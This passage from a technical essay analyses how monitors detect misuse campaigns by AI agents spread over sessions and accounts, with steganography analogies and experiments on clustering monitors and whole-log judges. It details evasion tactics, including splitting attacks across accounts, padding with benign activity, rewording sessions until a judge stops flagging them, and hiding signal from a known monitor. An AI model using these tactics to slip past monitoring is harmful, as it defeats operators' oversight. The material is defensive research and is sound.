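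Khilar also faced the problem of too many candidate groups. The campaign's 50 accounts made up 14–50% of each test population, far more than they would at a real provider. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector combined a reliable false-alarm rate with useful detection. In one series of tests, detection fell from 100% to zero as the campaign's share shrank from 20% to 0.5%. The true group still scored above the threshold at every share, but the detector no longer selected the right accounts to score.

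Knowing some of a campaign's accounts made it much easier to find the rest. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method identified 96–100% of the full set, but it was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds set on the test data. A defender might get the first 30% from a shared payment card or a victim's report, then use content to find the rest.

### What linking errors cost

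The overlap formula covers both missed links and false links, because missed links cause fragmentation and false links cause dilution. For example, the scheme that fills ten sessions of 10 actions has a ratio of 5.0 if the defender links exactly those ten. Suppose strong evidence connects seven of those sessions, and weaker evidence connects another 13, of which three belong to the scheme and ten are benign.

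A cautious defender pools only the seven. The unit has 70 actions, all harmful, and the formula gives:

5.0 × 70 ÷ √(70 × 100) ≈ 4.2

A generous defender pools all 20 sessions. This unit contains the whole scheme but also 100 benign actions:

5.0 × 100 ÷ √(200 × 100) ≈ 3.5

If the defender judges 10,000 such clusters, the threshold is 4.4. The chance of detection would be 72% with perfect links, but it is about 40% with the cautious choice and about 19% with the generous one.

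The defender can do better than either by weighting each session by the probability that it belongs. The proof of the matched filter still applies if the expected signal replaces the known one. The seven sessions each get a weight of 1, and the doubtful 13 each get a weight of 3/13. The ratio rises to 4.4, and the chance of detection rises to nearly 50%. If the defender must accept or reject each link, the rule from section 2 suggests adding a doubtful session to a large, entirely harmful pool only if the session is more likely than not to belong.

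One bad link can do much more damage than this if it brings in many other customers. If the scheme's sessions share an address with 1,000 other customers, each with 100 actions, pooling by address lowers the ratio from 5.0 to 0.16. Automatic linking makes this more likely, because software that joins A to B and B to C usually puts all three in one cluster. If each of the scheme's ten sessions has an independent 5% chance of a false link to that address, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them brings in all 1,000 customers. A defender can limit the damage by ignoring any identifier that too many customers share, but will then miss schemes that hide behind such identifiers.

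### Schemes that no single company can see

Better linking doesn't help if different companies hold the records. Suppose a scheme's 100 actions are split evenly among four providers, each of which scores 250,000 actions a month. Even if every provider groups its own 25 harmful actions perfectly, each gets a ratio of only 2.5. With 10,000 units per provider and a shared 5% false-alarm budget, the chance that any of them detects the scheme is about 5%. If they pooled the same evidence, the chance would be 72%.

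The providers could get that result without exchanging any prompts. If each reported only its total score for the group, the sum of the four totals would contain all the evidence. But the companies would need a common identifier to know which four groups to add up. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of extraction campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and these indicators can serve as the common identifier.

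The evidence can also be split between the provider and the victim. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that a victim sees what an agent does but not whose account runs it, while the provider sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. In 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. The two investigations had to connect before it became clear that the attack came from OpenAI's evaluation.

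Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make this connection deliberately. An authorized investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. The provider then searches its logs from a narrow period for that phrase. This narrows an enormous number of candidate sessions to one or a few, and nobody has to join the records of unrelated customers. The method works only after someone has noticed the agent, and only if a company that keeps logs hosts the model. An operator who rewrites incoming text can remove an exact phrase, so the researchers also tested signals carried by the content's meaning.

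Reid and colleagues warn that agents interacting across several companies can fail in ways that no single organization's controls can reach. Giving one company all the records would solve the detection problem, but customers have reasons to object. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* required customers of certain models to let AWS share their prompts and the model's outputs with the model's developer. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, a security analyst objected that regulated and European organizations had chosen AWS's model service because developers never saw their data. The European edition of AWS's guide now labels the sharing mode "legacy". Keeping the content inside AWS protects customers from the developer but stops the developer from combining that traffic with its own.

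Joining records reduces privacy even inside one company. Linking a person's work and private accounts reveals something that neither account does alone. A false link can expose an innocent customer's prompts to an investigator or cause that customer to lose access. In the example with 20 linked sessions, half of what an investigator would read has nothing to do with the scheme. Khilar adds that pooling everyone's queries into one statistic can leak information. If a monitor refuses one user's request because of what others have been asking, that user can learn something about the others from the refusal.

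## What size and shape would an adversary choose?

In the examples so far, the scheme was fixed. An adversary who knows how the defender pools scores can choose the scheme's size and shape in response, and will often prefer a large, faint footprint to a small, conspicuous one. But even if they can make every action as faint as they like, a footprint 100 times as large lets them hide only about seven times as much total signal. If each step has a minimum signal, they can take only a few dozen steps unnoticed in an account that contains nothing else.

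### Splitting and padding

An adversary can lower an account's signal-to-noise ratio by splitting the scheme over several accounts, which is fragmentation, or by adding benign activity to each account, which is dilution. Suppose the adversary splits K harmful actions evenly over g accounts, then adds enough benign activity to make each account p times as large. Each account has K/g harmful actions out of pK/g in total, so its ratio is:

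δ × (K/g) ÷ √(pK/g) = δ√K ÷ √(gp)

Only the product gp matters, so splitting and padding are interchangeable. For the 100 harmful actions in the running example, the ratio falls from 5.0 to 2.5 if the adversary uses four accounts with no padding, two accounts that are each half benign, or one account with 300 benign actions added.

Across the three cases, the chance of detection rises with the number of accounts because each extra account gives the defender another opportunity to catch the scheme. With 10,000 accounts and a threshold of 4.4, the defender would catch the scheme about 11% of the time with four accounts, 5% with two and 3% with one.

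Splitting the work across four accounts and padding a single account also call for different remedies. Linking the four accounts brings the ratio back to 5.0 but doesn't help against padding. A smaller unit, such as a session, can undo the padding if the harmful actions are close together. If benign scores from the same account have a correlation of 0.01, the ratio is about 2.2 with four accounts but only 1.1 with one padded account. Comparing the account with its own past would remove most of that difference.

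Otherwise, the adversary's choice depends on price. Accounts cost money or effort to obtain, and benign activity costs usage fees and time.

### The square-root law

Suppose the adversary can make the signal of each action as small as they like by doing a smaller part of the job in each. The scheme's total signal is Kδ. If the defender pools exactly the right actions, the ratio is δ√K, and the adversary has to keep it below some limit t. The per-action signal can then be at most t/√K, and the total signal that stays hidden is at most:

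K × t/√K = t√K

Under the square-root law, quadrupling the footprint only doubles the total signal that can stay hidden, because each action must be half as suspicious.

In the running example, the limit is √(2 ln(number of units)), and a scheme at that limit has a slightly better than even chance of escaping. A million actions contain 10,000 units of 100 actions, which gives a limit of 4.3 and a hidden total of 43. They contain only 100 units of 10,000 actions, which gives a limit of 3.0 and a hidden total of about 300. Making the footprint 100 times as large multiplies the hidden total by about seven instead of ten, because the limit is lower when there are fewer units.

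Many steps can't be divided indefinitely. If every step has a signal of at least 0.5, an account that contains only the scheme reaches the limit of 4.3 at about 74 steps. (The earlier figure of 76 allowed the number of units to change with the scheme's size.) With 74 steps, the defender has about a 45% chance of detecting the scheme. An adversary who wanted a 90% chance of escaping could take only about 39 steps.

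If an adversary pads an account with harmless actions, the number of harmful steps it can hide again grows with the square root of the account's total actions. For m actions, the limit allows about 8.6√m harmful steps. That is 271 for 1,000 actions and 858 for 10,000, so ten times as much activity hides only about three times as many harmful steps.

If the defender can't link accounts, the number of steps an adversary can hide grows at first in proportion to the number of accounts. But a large enough scheme becomes visible when the defender pools all activity, like the 5,000 scattered actions in the earlier example. The number of steps that can stay hidden across the whole platform therefore also grows only as the square root of total activity, provided nothing else shifts all the scores at once.

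### Hiding a message in many photographs

Researchers in steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files, have studied this game since 2006. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagined a criminal who hides information in the photographs on a computer. The authorities' program estimates how much hidden data each photograph contains, but it is so inaccurate that testing thousands of photographs individually would produce many false alarms. The authorities therefore have to pool the results. The criminal has to decide whether to fill a few photographs or put a little in each.

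The sender's best choice depends on the pooling rule of the authorities, whom researchers call the Warden. If the Warden averages the estimates, how the sender divides the message makes no difference. If the Warden counts how many estimates are above zero, the sender should fill as few photographs as possible, because a full photograph adds no more to the count than one holding a little data.

The same logic applies to suspicion scores. The next table shows three ways to divide a total signal of 50 among an account's 100 actions. The defender monitors 10,000 such accounts and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The last column adds the highest-score rule discussed earlier.

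| How the signal is divided | Sum of scores | Number of scores above zero | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actions with a δ of 0.5 | 72% | about 24% | under 0.01% |
| 10 actions with a δ of 5 | 72% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 action with a δ of 50 | 72% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |

An adversary would concentrate the signal in a few scores if it knew that the defender counted suspicious scores, and would spread it over many if it knew that the defender looked at the highest score. If the defender sums the scores, the adversary gains nothing by doing either.

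Ker also analyzed a more elaborate rule that estimates both how many photographs the sender used and how full they are. Against this rule, the sender should spread a small message over all the photographs but pack a large one into as few as possible, and an intermediate spread is never best.

For all three rules, the amount of data that can stay hidden grows as the square root of the number of photographs, as long as the detector's errors have a finite variance. Extreme errors weaken the averaging rule. The detector's errors in Ker's experiments had such heavy tails that, in theory, 100 times as many photographs would hide about 17 times as much data, rather than 10 times as much, from a Warden who averages.

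Ker tested the rules on 14,000 photographs in tens of millions of trials. Detection was poor when the message used 1% of the capacity of 10 photographs, 0.3% of the capacity of 100, or 0.1% of the capacity of 1,000. The sender with 1,000 photographs had 100 times as many as the sender with 10 but hid only ten times as much data, as the square-root law predicts. With more photographs at the same percentages, detection quickly became reliable. Averaging generally worked best over the range tested.

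But on some other kinds of image, the detector overestimated the hidden data by 0.5% of capacity or more, and with many images this small bias was enough to give the Warden a large number of false alarms. A constant bias looks the same as a sender who puts the same small amount of data in every image. Training the detector on the right kind of image solved the problem, but the Warden may not know which kind that is.

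The square-root law also applies within a single image, with the number of pixels replacing the number of photographs. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) repeated experiments from 2008 with newer hiding and detection methods on two large image sets, and found that the law still held. With modern hiding methods, capacity seemed to grow slightly faster than the square root, by a logarithmic factor.

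### When the Warden knows how the sender divides the message

The Warden may learn how the sender spreads the message. *Practical Strategies for Content-Adaptive Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Cogranne, Sedighi and Fridrich, 2017) covers this case. The Warden's best detector is then a matched filter, and the sender tries to make it as weak as possible.

The matched filter's ratio is the square root of the sum of the squared signals. It is 5.0 when the signal is spread over the table's 100 actions, 15.8 when it is spread over ten and 50 when it is all in one. The sender should therefore spread the signal evenly if every action reveals the same amount.

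However, a photograph of a clear sky reveals hidden data more readily than one of gravel. In *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich model the signal in each photograph as b times the amount of hidden data, where b is larger for more revealing photographs. The sender minimizes the sum of squared signals by dividing the data among the photographs in proportion to 1/b². A photograph half as revealing as another therefore gets four times as much data.

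The signal in each photograph is then proportional to 1/b, and so are the weights of the matched filter. With these weights, moving data from one photograph to another leaves the pooled signal unchanged, because the weight 1/b cancels the factor b. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the sender can't gain by changing how the data is divided and the Warden can't gain by changing the weights. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, report that when both players use the same detector, the sender divides the data this way in the game's only equilibrium.

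This suggests that a defender who monitors agents should give extra weight to the kinds of action where harm raises suspicion least. Weighting by suspicion alone would encourage an adversary to move the scheme into those actions. But the defender would need to know how suspicion rises with harm for each kind of action, which is much harder to measure for agents than for photographs.

### Why larger batches help the sender at first

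Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, found that when a sender hides the same amount of data per photograph, detection becomes less likely at first as photographs are added to the batch, then levels off and eventually becomes more likely. They called the sender's initial improvement the "bag gain". The square-root law might suggest that the sender would become easier to catch with every photograph added.

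Dworetzky and Fridrich explain it using a model with two kinds of photograph, revealing and unrevealing. A sender with a single photograph may have only a revealing one. A batch of ten probably includes some unrevealing ones, and the sender can hide most of the message in those. Once batches are large enough to contain a typical mixture, adding more photographs no longer improves the sender's options, but it still gives the Warden more evidence. A sender who puts the same amount in every photograph never benefits from larger batches.

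In experiments on real photographs, the best batch size for the adversary lowered the Warden's performance by up to about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich's *Observing Bag Gain in JPEG Batch Steganography* reports a smaller effect for compressed images. The reduction was at most 0.065, and the best batches had two to eight images.

If the total message is fixed instead, adding photographs keeps lowering the chance of detection, but the sender has to transmit more data. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2024), in *How to Form Bags in Batch Steganography*, model a message that would fill 15 photographs. If the Warden's false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, the sender needs 46 photographs to keep the chance of detection below 1%, or 34 if the sender favors those that are hard to check.

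An adversary who uses agents faces a similar trade-off. Adding a few more accounts might let the adversary avoid the most revealing steps, but continuing to add them at the same rate gives the defender more and more evidence.

### When some photographs reveal almost nothing

The square-root law assumes that every bit of hidden data produces some signal. Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024), in *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, found that when the sender uses a detector to choose where to hide data, the amount hidden grows as the number of photographs to the power 0.85, for at least tens of thousands of photographs. With 100 times as many photographs, the sender could hide about 50 times as much data, compared with 10 times under the square-root law. The growth was faster because the detector hardly reacted to hidden data in a substantial share of the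 photographs.

In that result, the sender and the Warden had the same detector. In a 2025 paper, Dworetzky and Fridrich gave them different detectors, chosen from three neural networks and an older type of classifier, and tested batches of 16 to 4,096 photographs. A mismatch generally lowered the exponent, even when the Warden's detector was the worse of the two.

The size of the effect depended on how much the sender trusted the detector. One sender used the older classifier to adjust the amount of data in each photograph so that all of them produced equal signals. Against one of the networks, the exponent was 0.50, which again matched the square-root law. Another sender completely filled the photographs that the older classifier rated safest. Against a different network, the exponent was only 0.13, so 100 times as many photographs would hide less than twice as much data.

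Dworetzky and Fridrich advise the Warden to keep the detector secret and make it different from the sender's. But if a company monitors agents with a publicly available model, an adversary can run the same model and see which actions it scores as harmless. The next section discusses staged attacks on AI monitors, which test how much this knowledge helps.

The Warden also has to decide how to pool a batch of unknown size. In *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis*, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on batches of different sizes with messages of different lengths. It detected hidden data more accurately than earlier pooling rules. A defender could train a model on simulated schemes of many sizes, but the simulations would have to include the sizes and shapes that adversaries are likely to choose.

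### Hiding a radio signal in noise

The same law appears in covert communication, where the sender hides the fact that they are transmitting by radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), Alice transmits to Bob while Willie, the warden, listens. Her signal must be faint enough for Willie to mistake it for ordinary noise, but strong enough for Bob to read through noise of his own.

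Bash and colleagues prove that Alice can send Bob a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of the channel while the sum of Willie's false-alarm and miss rates stays close to 100%, which makes his detector almost useless. Alice and Bob must share a secret codebook, and Alice must know a lower bound on Willie's noise. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either Willie eventually detects her almost every time or Bob can't read the message reliably. As n grows, the total number of bits she can send increases, but the number per use falls toward zero.

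Alice is harder to detect if Willie doesn't know when she will transmit. In *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014), the same three researchers let her secretly choose one of T time slots. Willie has to watch all the slots and raise his threshold to avoid false alarms, so the number of bits she can send undetected can grow as √(n log T) instead of √n.

The same effect occurs in the running example. A defender who knew which of the 10,000 accounts to watch could use a threshold of about 1.6 instead of 4.4. Because the defender doesn't know, an adversary can hide about 2.7 times as much signal in that account.

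The square-root limit can disappear if Willie isn't sure how strong the ordinary noise is. According to *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017), Alice can then send hidden bits at a rate that doesn't fall to zero. Ker's biased detector causes the same problem, because collecting more data doesn't help a defender who doesn't know the normal level.

Correlation within accounts has a similar effect on AI monitors. With a correlation of 0.01, an account in which every action has a δ of 0.4 can't exceed a ratio of 4, so it would usually stay below the threshold of 4.4 however long it continued. The hidden total would then grow in proportion to K instead of √K. A baseline from before the scheme began would roughly restore the square-root limit, but only until uncertainty in the baseline became the main source of noise.

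### Dividing the false-alarm budget against an opponent

A defender who divides the false-alarm budget among several sizes must consider which size the adversary will choose. In the earlier comparison of five levels, a monitor that split the budget equally caught the single-action scheme 27% of the time and the 10,000-action scheme 90% of the time. An adversary who could choose any of the five sizes and gained equally from each would choose the single action.

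A single threshold for all five levels catches a scheme of any size 36% of the time. No other division of the same budget has a better worst case, because lowering the threshold for one size means raising it for another. The plain scan is therefore the safest choice against an adversary who chooses the scheme's size, although it wasted evidence when the size was merely unknown.

The adversary's choice changes if schemes of some sizes do more damage than others. Suppose the scheme of 10,000 actions does four units of damage and the single action does one. With a single threshold, both escape 64% of the time, so the larger scheme does an average of 2.56 units of damage without being caught. With equal shares, the average is 0.40 for the larger scheme and 0.73 for the smaller one. The defender should try to equalize this average damage across sizes, so that the adversary gains nothing by choosing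 one size over another.

Some schemes will usually go undetected however the defender divides the budget. If the adversary spreads the running example's total signal of 50 over 10,000 actions, the ratio is 0.5. Even a defender who used the whole budget on groups of that size would catch the scheme about 0.3% of the time.

### Randomizing the monitor

Testing all five sizes every month raises the threshold very little, so it is much better than trying to surprise the adversary by testing one size chosen at random each month. For schemes with a ratio of 5.0, testing one random size would catch the single action only about 7% of the time and the scheme of 10,000 actions about 20% of the time.

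Randomizing the boundaries of units is more useful. An adversary who knows where the boundaries are can split the scheme evenly across one, which lowers the chance of detection from 72% to 5%. Random boundaries raise the chance of detection to about 30% on average. A sliding window raises it to about 60% but takes more computation.

Random checks also work well against large, faint footprints. Suppose investigators choose 1,000 of the million actions at random each month and examine each one closely enough to recognize any harm. They have about a 10% chance of finding at least one action from a scheme of 100 actions, but are almost certain to find one from a scheme of 10,000. Making each action fainter to the automatic monitor doesn't help the adversary evade these checks. But the checks fail if the steps look harmless even on close examination.

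### Raising the price of accounts

The splitting and padding formula also shows how much a defender can achieve by making accounts more expensive. Suppose an account costs the adversary a, each benign action costs b, and the adversary wants to lower the ratio by a factor c. They need gp to equal c². If they can choose any combination of accounts and padding, the lowest possible cost is:

2c√(abK) − bK

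If an account costs 100 and a benign action costs 1 (both prices are invented), the adversary must spend at least 900 to lower the running example's ratio from 5.0 to 1.0. If accounts cost four times as much, the minimum rises only to about 1,900, because the adversary can replace some accounts with padding.

Doubling the per-action signal, so that each harmful action looks twice as suspicious to the monitor, would also raise the cost to 1,900 at the original prices. In this model, that has the same effect on cost as quadrupling the price of accounts. Linking accounts makes splitting useless at any price, so the adversary can only use padding.

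### How agents differ from photographs

In steganography, every hidden bit is worth about the same to the sender, who can move it from one photograph to another. The steps of an attack aren't interchangeable. An attacker may need one particular password, and the action that obtains it may be conspicuous however much benign activity surrounds it. Another action can do great harm while looking ordinary. The square-root law limits the total signal that can stay hidden, but the harm isn't necessarily proportional to that signal.

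An unfinished break-in may also achieve nothing, whereas part of a secret message may still be useful. When a scheme does no harm until its last step, a defender who catches it before then can prevent all the harm, even if they missed most of the earlier actions.

Time can help either the adversary or the defender. A sender can wait until enough photographs are available, but a thief may have to finish before the employee changes the password. With a minimum signal of 0.5 per step and 1,000 actions a month in one account, the limit is about 271 harmful steps in a month. Over six months, it is about 665 if the defender pools the whole period, but about 1,630 if the defender starts again each month. A short retention period can therefore make the limit grow in proportion to time rather than to the square root of time, unless the defender keeps a running score after deleting the text.

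The sender in the photograph experiments also gets unlimited private practice with a detector, whereas an adversary who can't run a copy of an AI company's monitor learns about it mainly by risking accounts. Some harmful behavior, such as the faulty coding model's, involves no strategy and doesn't react to the defender's thresholds. For such behavior, a defender can concentrate on the sizes that are likely to occur instead of those an opponent would choose.

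## What do experiments on AI agents show?

A monitor that judges each session separately misses many schemes that span several sessions. In one comparison, pooling sessions by user raised recall from 45% to 75%. There is less evidence that a group can be too large, and most of it comes from language models that read long logs instead of adding up scores. None of the experiments shows whether the loss from choosing the wrong group size follows the square-root rule.

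### Judging one session or one user

Isak and Dressman first measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful task into steps. They gave nine language models the same steps from two harmful tasks in three ways: all in one prompt, one at a time in the same conversation, or each in a new session. An attempt succeeded if the results covered at least half of a list of things the attacker would need. Over 1,080 attempts, the success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures with separate sessions. A model that can refuse is like a monitor that sees only the text it is given, and more of the task got through when the model saw less of it at once. For two of the nine models, though, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

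They then ran three detectors on their 336 scenarios, with the same language model as the judge in each. The harmless scenarios came from ordinary chat logs and failed attack attempts. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the reported percentages match these counts:

| What the detector uses | Attacks caught, out of 168 | False alarms, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
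| The 20 messages in a user's history that most resemble known attacks | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| A checklist covering all of a user's sessions (Magnet) | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Pooling by user caught about 50 more attacks than judging sessions one at a time and added only three or four false alarms. One of the two detectors that pool by user caught five more attacks than the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing to judge users rather than single sessions therefore mattered much more here than the method of pooling.

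Magnet is an expert-written checklist of the kind described in section 3, and it is similarly weak against attacks that nobody has listed. A language model checks what the agent produced in each session for attack components and adds any it finds to the user's record. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a set share of the components of any one attack. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one account.

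### Pooling across accounts

In 2026, Brown and colleagues tested attackers that use several accounts. One model was given the whole goal and handed small pieces of work to other agents. Each agent had its own account and received only a description that sounded like ordinary engineering. On a set of difficult security exercises, the coordinating model solved none alone but 37–40% by delegating this way. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor that read one context at a time caught nearly every attack whose steps were all in one context, but only 20% of those distributed across agents.

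The clustering monitor (section 1) gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. It stores the suspicious requests in each cluster. When the k highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, a second language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse the current request. The second model also does this when a single request is suspicious enough by itself. Because the monitor adds up only the highest scores, harmless requests in the same cluster don't dilute the total. The second model reads so few requests that about 99% of them have almost no extra delay.

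To test the monitor, the researchers hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats. They repeated this five times with new harmless conversations. Both monitors used the same language model to score requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 2.7% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Clustering | 2.4–3.1% | 81.1–87.2% |
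| 100 | One context at a time | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Clustering | 1.47% | 65.8% |

In the busier stream, to reach a recall of 85.0%, the clustering monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations and the standard monitor 9.0%. The clustering monitor also stopped attacks about 30% sooner. The standard monitor's recall in this table is much higher than the 20% in the earlier comparison, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

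According to Brown and colleagues, clustering's advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table alone doesn't show this, because clustering leads by 6–12 percentage points in the smaller stream and by about 11 in the larger one, and the false-positive rates differ between the streams.

However, there is good reason to expect the advantage to narrow as traffic grows. If a monitor judges each context separately, its recall at a given false-positive rate doesn't depend on how much other traffic there is. But in a busier stream, each cluster collects more harmless requests, so their k highest scores tend to be higher. If benign scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the ten highest of 100 add up to about 17 on average, and the ten highest of 1,000 to about 26. The threshold for clusters therefore has to rise to keep the same false-positive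 rate, while the attack's scores stay the same.

A large provider may well have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so these tests can't show how much of the advantage would remain for such a provider. At that scale, even a low false-positive rate means refusing many harmless conversations. A rate of 1.47%, for example, means refusing 400 out of 27,200.

Brown and colleagues also had six people try to defeat successive versions of the monitor for two months. These red-teamers could see the monitor's scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. They could split an attack between neighboring clusters by changing their vocabulary, so fragmentation also occurs when groups are defined by content. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several related clusters instead of one. The red-teamers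 also found that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, because people reuse variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts. The more related activity there was in other sessions, the more harmful requests the monitor flagged. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but adding activity from other sessions still helped beyond that point.

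Clustering works only if the pieces of an attack resemble one another or share some other link. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies against attackers whose accounts the provider couldn't link. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked more harmless requests than the researchers allowed.

### Hiding harmful requests among harmless ones

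An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to measuring how dilution affects a monitor that pools requests by user. It simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. Harmful users mixed fragments of harmful tasks with harmless requests in varying proportions.

The first monitor read only a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100. It worked well when half of a harmful user's requests were harmful, but failed when the user added many harmless ones, because these pushed the harmful requests out of the set it read. A second monitor kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and gave them to a language model to judge. This worked better, but its precision also fell as the share of harmful requests shrank.

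The researchers measured performance by the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. One language model's score rose from 71% when it judged single requests to 86% when it judged users by their 30 most suspicious requests. The score of a smaller model trained on examples of the same attacks rose only from 76% to 79%. The benefit of judging requests together therefore depended on how well the monitor could reason about many of them.

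These percentages also give a rough estimate of the per-action signal, δ, in practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the trained model's 76% on single requests corresponds to a δ of about 1.0. Before training, the same model scored 60%, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.36. The running example's δ of 0.5 lies between the two. With a δ of 1.0, adding up 30 independent harmful scores would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.5 and an almost perfect ranking of users. The 86% corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.5. Some of the difference is due to the harmless requests in the mix, and some may be due to the judge, which forms an overall impression of the requests instead of adding up their scores.

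The test was also easier than real monitoring because the researchers built each user's history by drawing requests at random, so the simulated users lack the habits of real ones. Habits can make one user's scores correlated, and section 3 showed that even a slight correlation makes a large unit much less effective. The harmless conversations in the clustering experiments were also random samples from public collections.

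Isak and Dressman also ran a dilution test, in which they added more and more harmless sessions to each attack. All three of their detectors stayed fairly stable. This result is in tension with the claim in their introduction that a compressed history can no longer be used to tell attackers from harmless users when harmless sessions dilute the signal.

The result isn't surprising, though, because none of the three detectors averages over a user's activity. The per-session detector ignores other sessions. Harmless sessions usually add no ticks to a checklist and rarely contain any of the 20 most suspicious messages. The square-root rule applies to monitors that add up every score, and the test didn't include one.

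In a different test, the compressed history failed when the attacker added many copies of one session. Its recall was 59% with no copies and between 64% and 71% with 5 to 15, but fell to 44% with 20 and 43% with 25. The compressed history holds only 20 messages, so copies of one step can push out the rest of the attack. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73% because ticking the same component twice changes nothing.

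### When a language model reads the whole log

A company could also give a language model the entire log and ask for one verdict, instead of scoring actions and pooling the scores. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with 26 simulated attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which were designed to resemble attacks. Each attack scenario had 22 to 40 messages, of which an average of about four belonged to the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario in three ways: one session at a time, from the whole log, and from up to 50 entries that a ranking program had picked as the most suspicious.

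In a second round, another model reworded the 113 sessions that the per-session judge had flagged. It revised each session until the judge no longer flagged it, or for at most six attempts, but had to keep details that connect sessions, such as file names and web addresses. The judge no longer flagged 90 of the sessions after these revisions.

| What the judge reads | Attacks caught, out of 26 | Caught after rewording | False alarms, out of 28 |
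|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The whole log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 entries | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The per-session judge caught all the original attacks but raised false alarms on 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. It flagged a scenario if it flagged any of the sessions in it. Harmless scenarios had about 17 sessions each, so a false-alarm rate of about 3% per session is enough to produce that many false alarms. The other two judges gave one verdict per scenario, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

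The rewording was designed to worsen the per-session judge's performance, but it worsened the whole-log judge's almost as much, even though the log still contained the details that connect the sessions. Azarafrooz suggests that the rewording made each session look like authorized work, and that the model treated it as authorized whether it read one session or all of them.

After rewording, the per-session judge caught 14 of the 26 attacks and the whole-log judge caught 13. Both caught eight and both missed seven. The whole-log judge alone caught five attacks in which no single session looked harmful enough, which is the effect of fragmentation. The per-session judge alone caught six attacks in which at least one session still looked harmful when read separately, but the same model missed them when it read the whole log. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, because a few anomalies in a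 long series of apparently authorized tasks can pass for routine noise.

The selection of 50 entries caught five of the six attacks that only the per-session judge had caught, four of the five that only the whole-log judge had caught, and two that both judges had missed.

The longest logs were around 133,000 tokens and the model can read a million, so the whole-log judge didn't fail for lack of space. But the dilution here differs from the kind in section 2, where the noise in a total grows with the square root of the number of actions. No comparable formula describes how a language model's verdict changes as a log gets longer, and Azarafrooz didn't vary the amount of harmless text. Some of the six cases may also be due to the per-session judge raising alarms more readily.

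It is also unclear why the selection helped. The attack scenarios had at most 40 messages, so if each message took up one entry, a list of 50 would have had room for all of them. The ranking program also merged similar messages and sorted them by suspicion, and the judge received different instructions. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

With only 26 attacks, chance could explain much of the difference between the judges. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 54–86% for a judge that catches 19 attacks and 32–68% for one that catches 13. The judge reading the selection and the judge reading the whole log disagreed on eight of the reworded attacks, and the one reading the selection caught seven of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The data were synthetic, all the judges came from one model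 family, and nobody had tuned their instructions. Azarafrooz recommends treating every number as directional.

The lack of tuning may matter a lot, because language models can overlook clear evidence even in a short text. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models whether an assistant had given a user somebody else's data. In the easiest cases, the value in the reply was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models were right only 61% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In a related test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 59% to 84%. So when a judge misses an attack in a long log, the cause could be its instructions rather than the size of the unit.

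Keeping track of the right evidence can also matter more than reading more. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which attackers spread harmful code over a series of proposed changes to a program. A monitor that followed suspicious links from one change to the next did much better than monitors that read more of the history. Combined with other monitors, it cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

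### Comparing one group of runs with another

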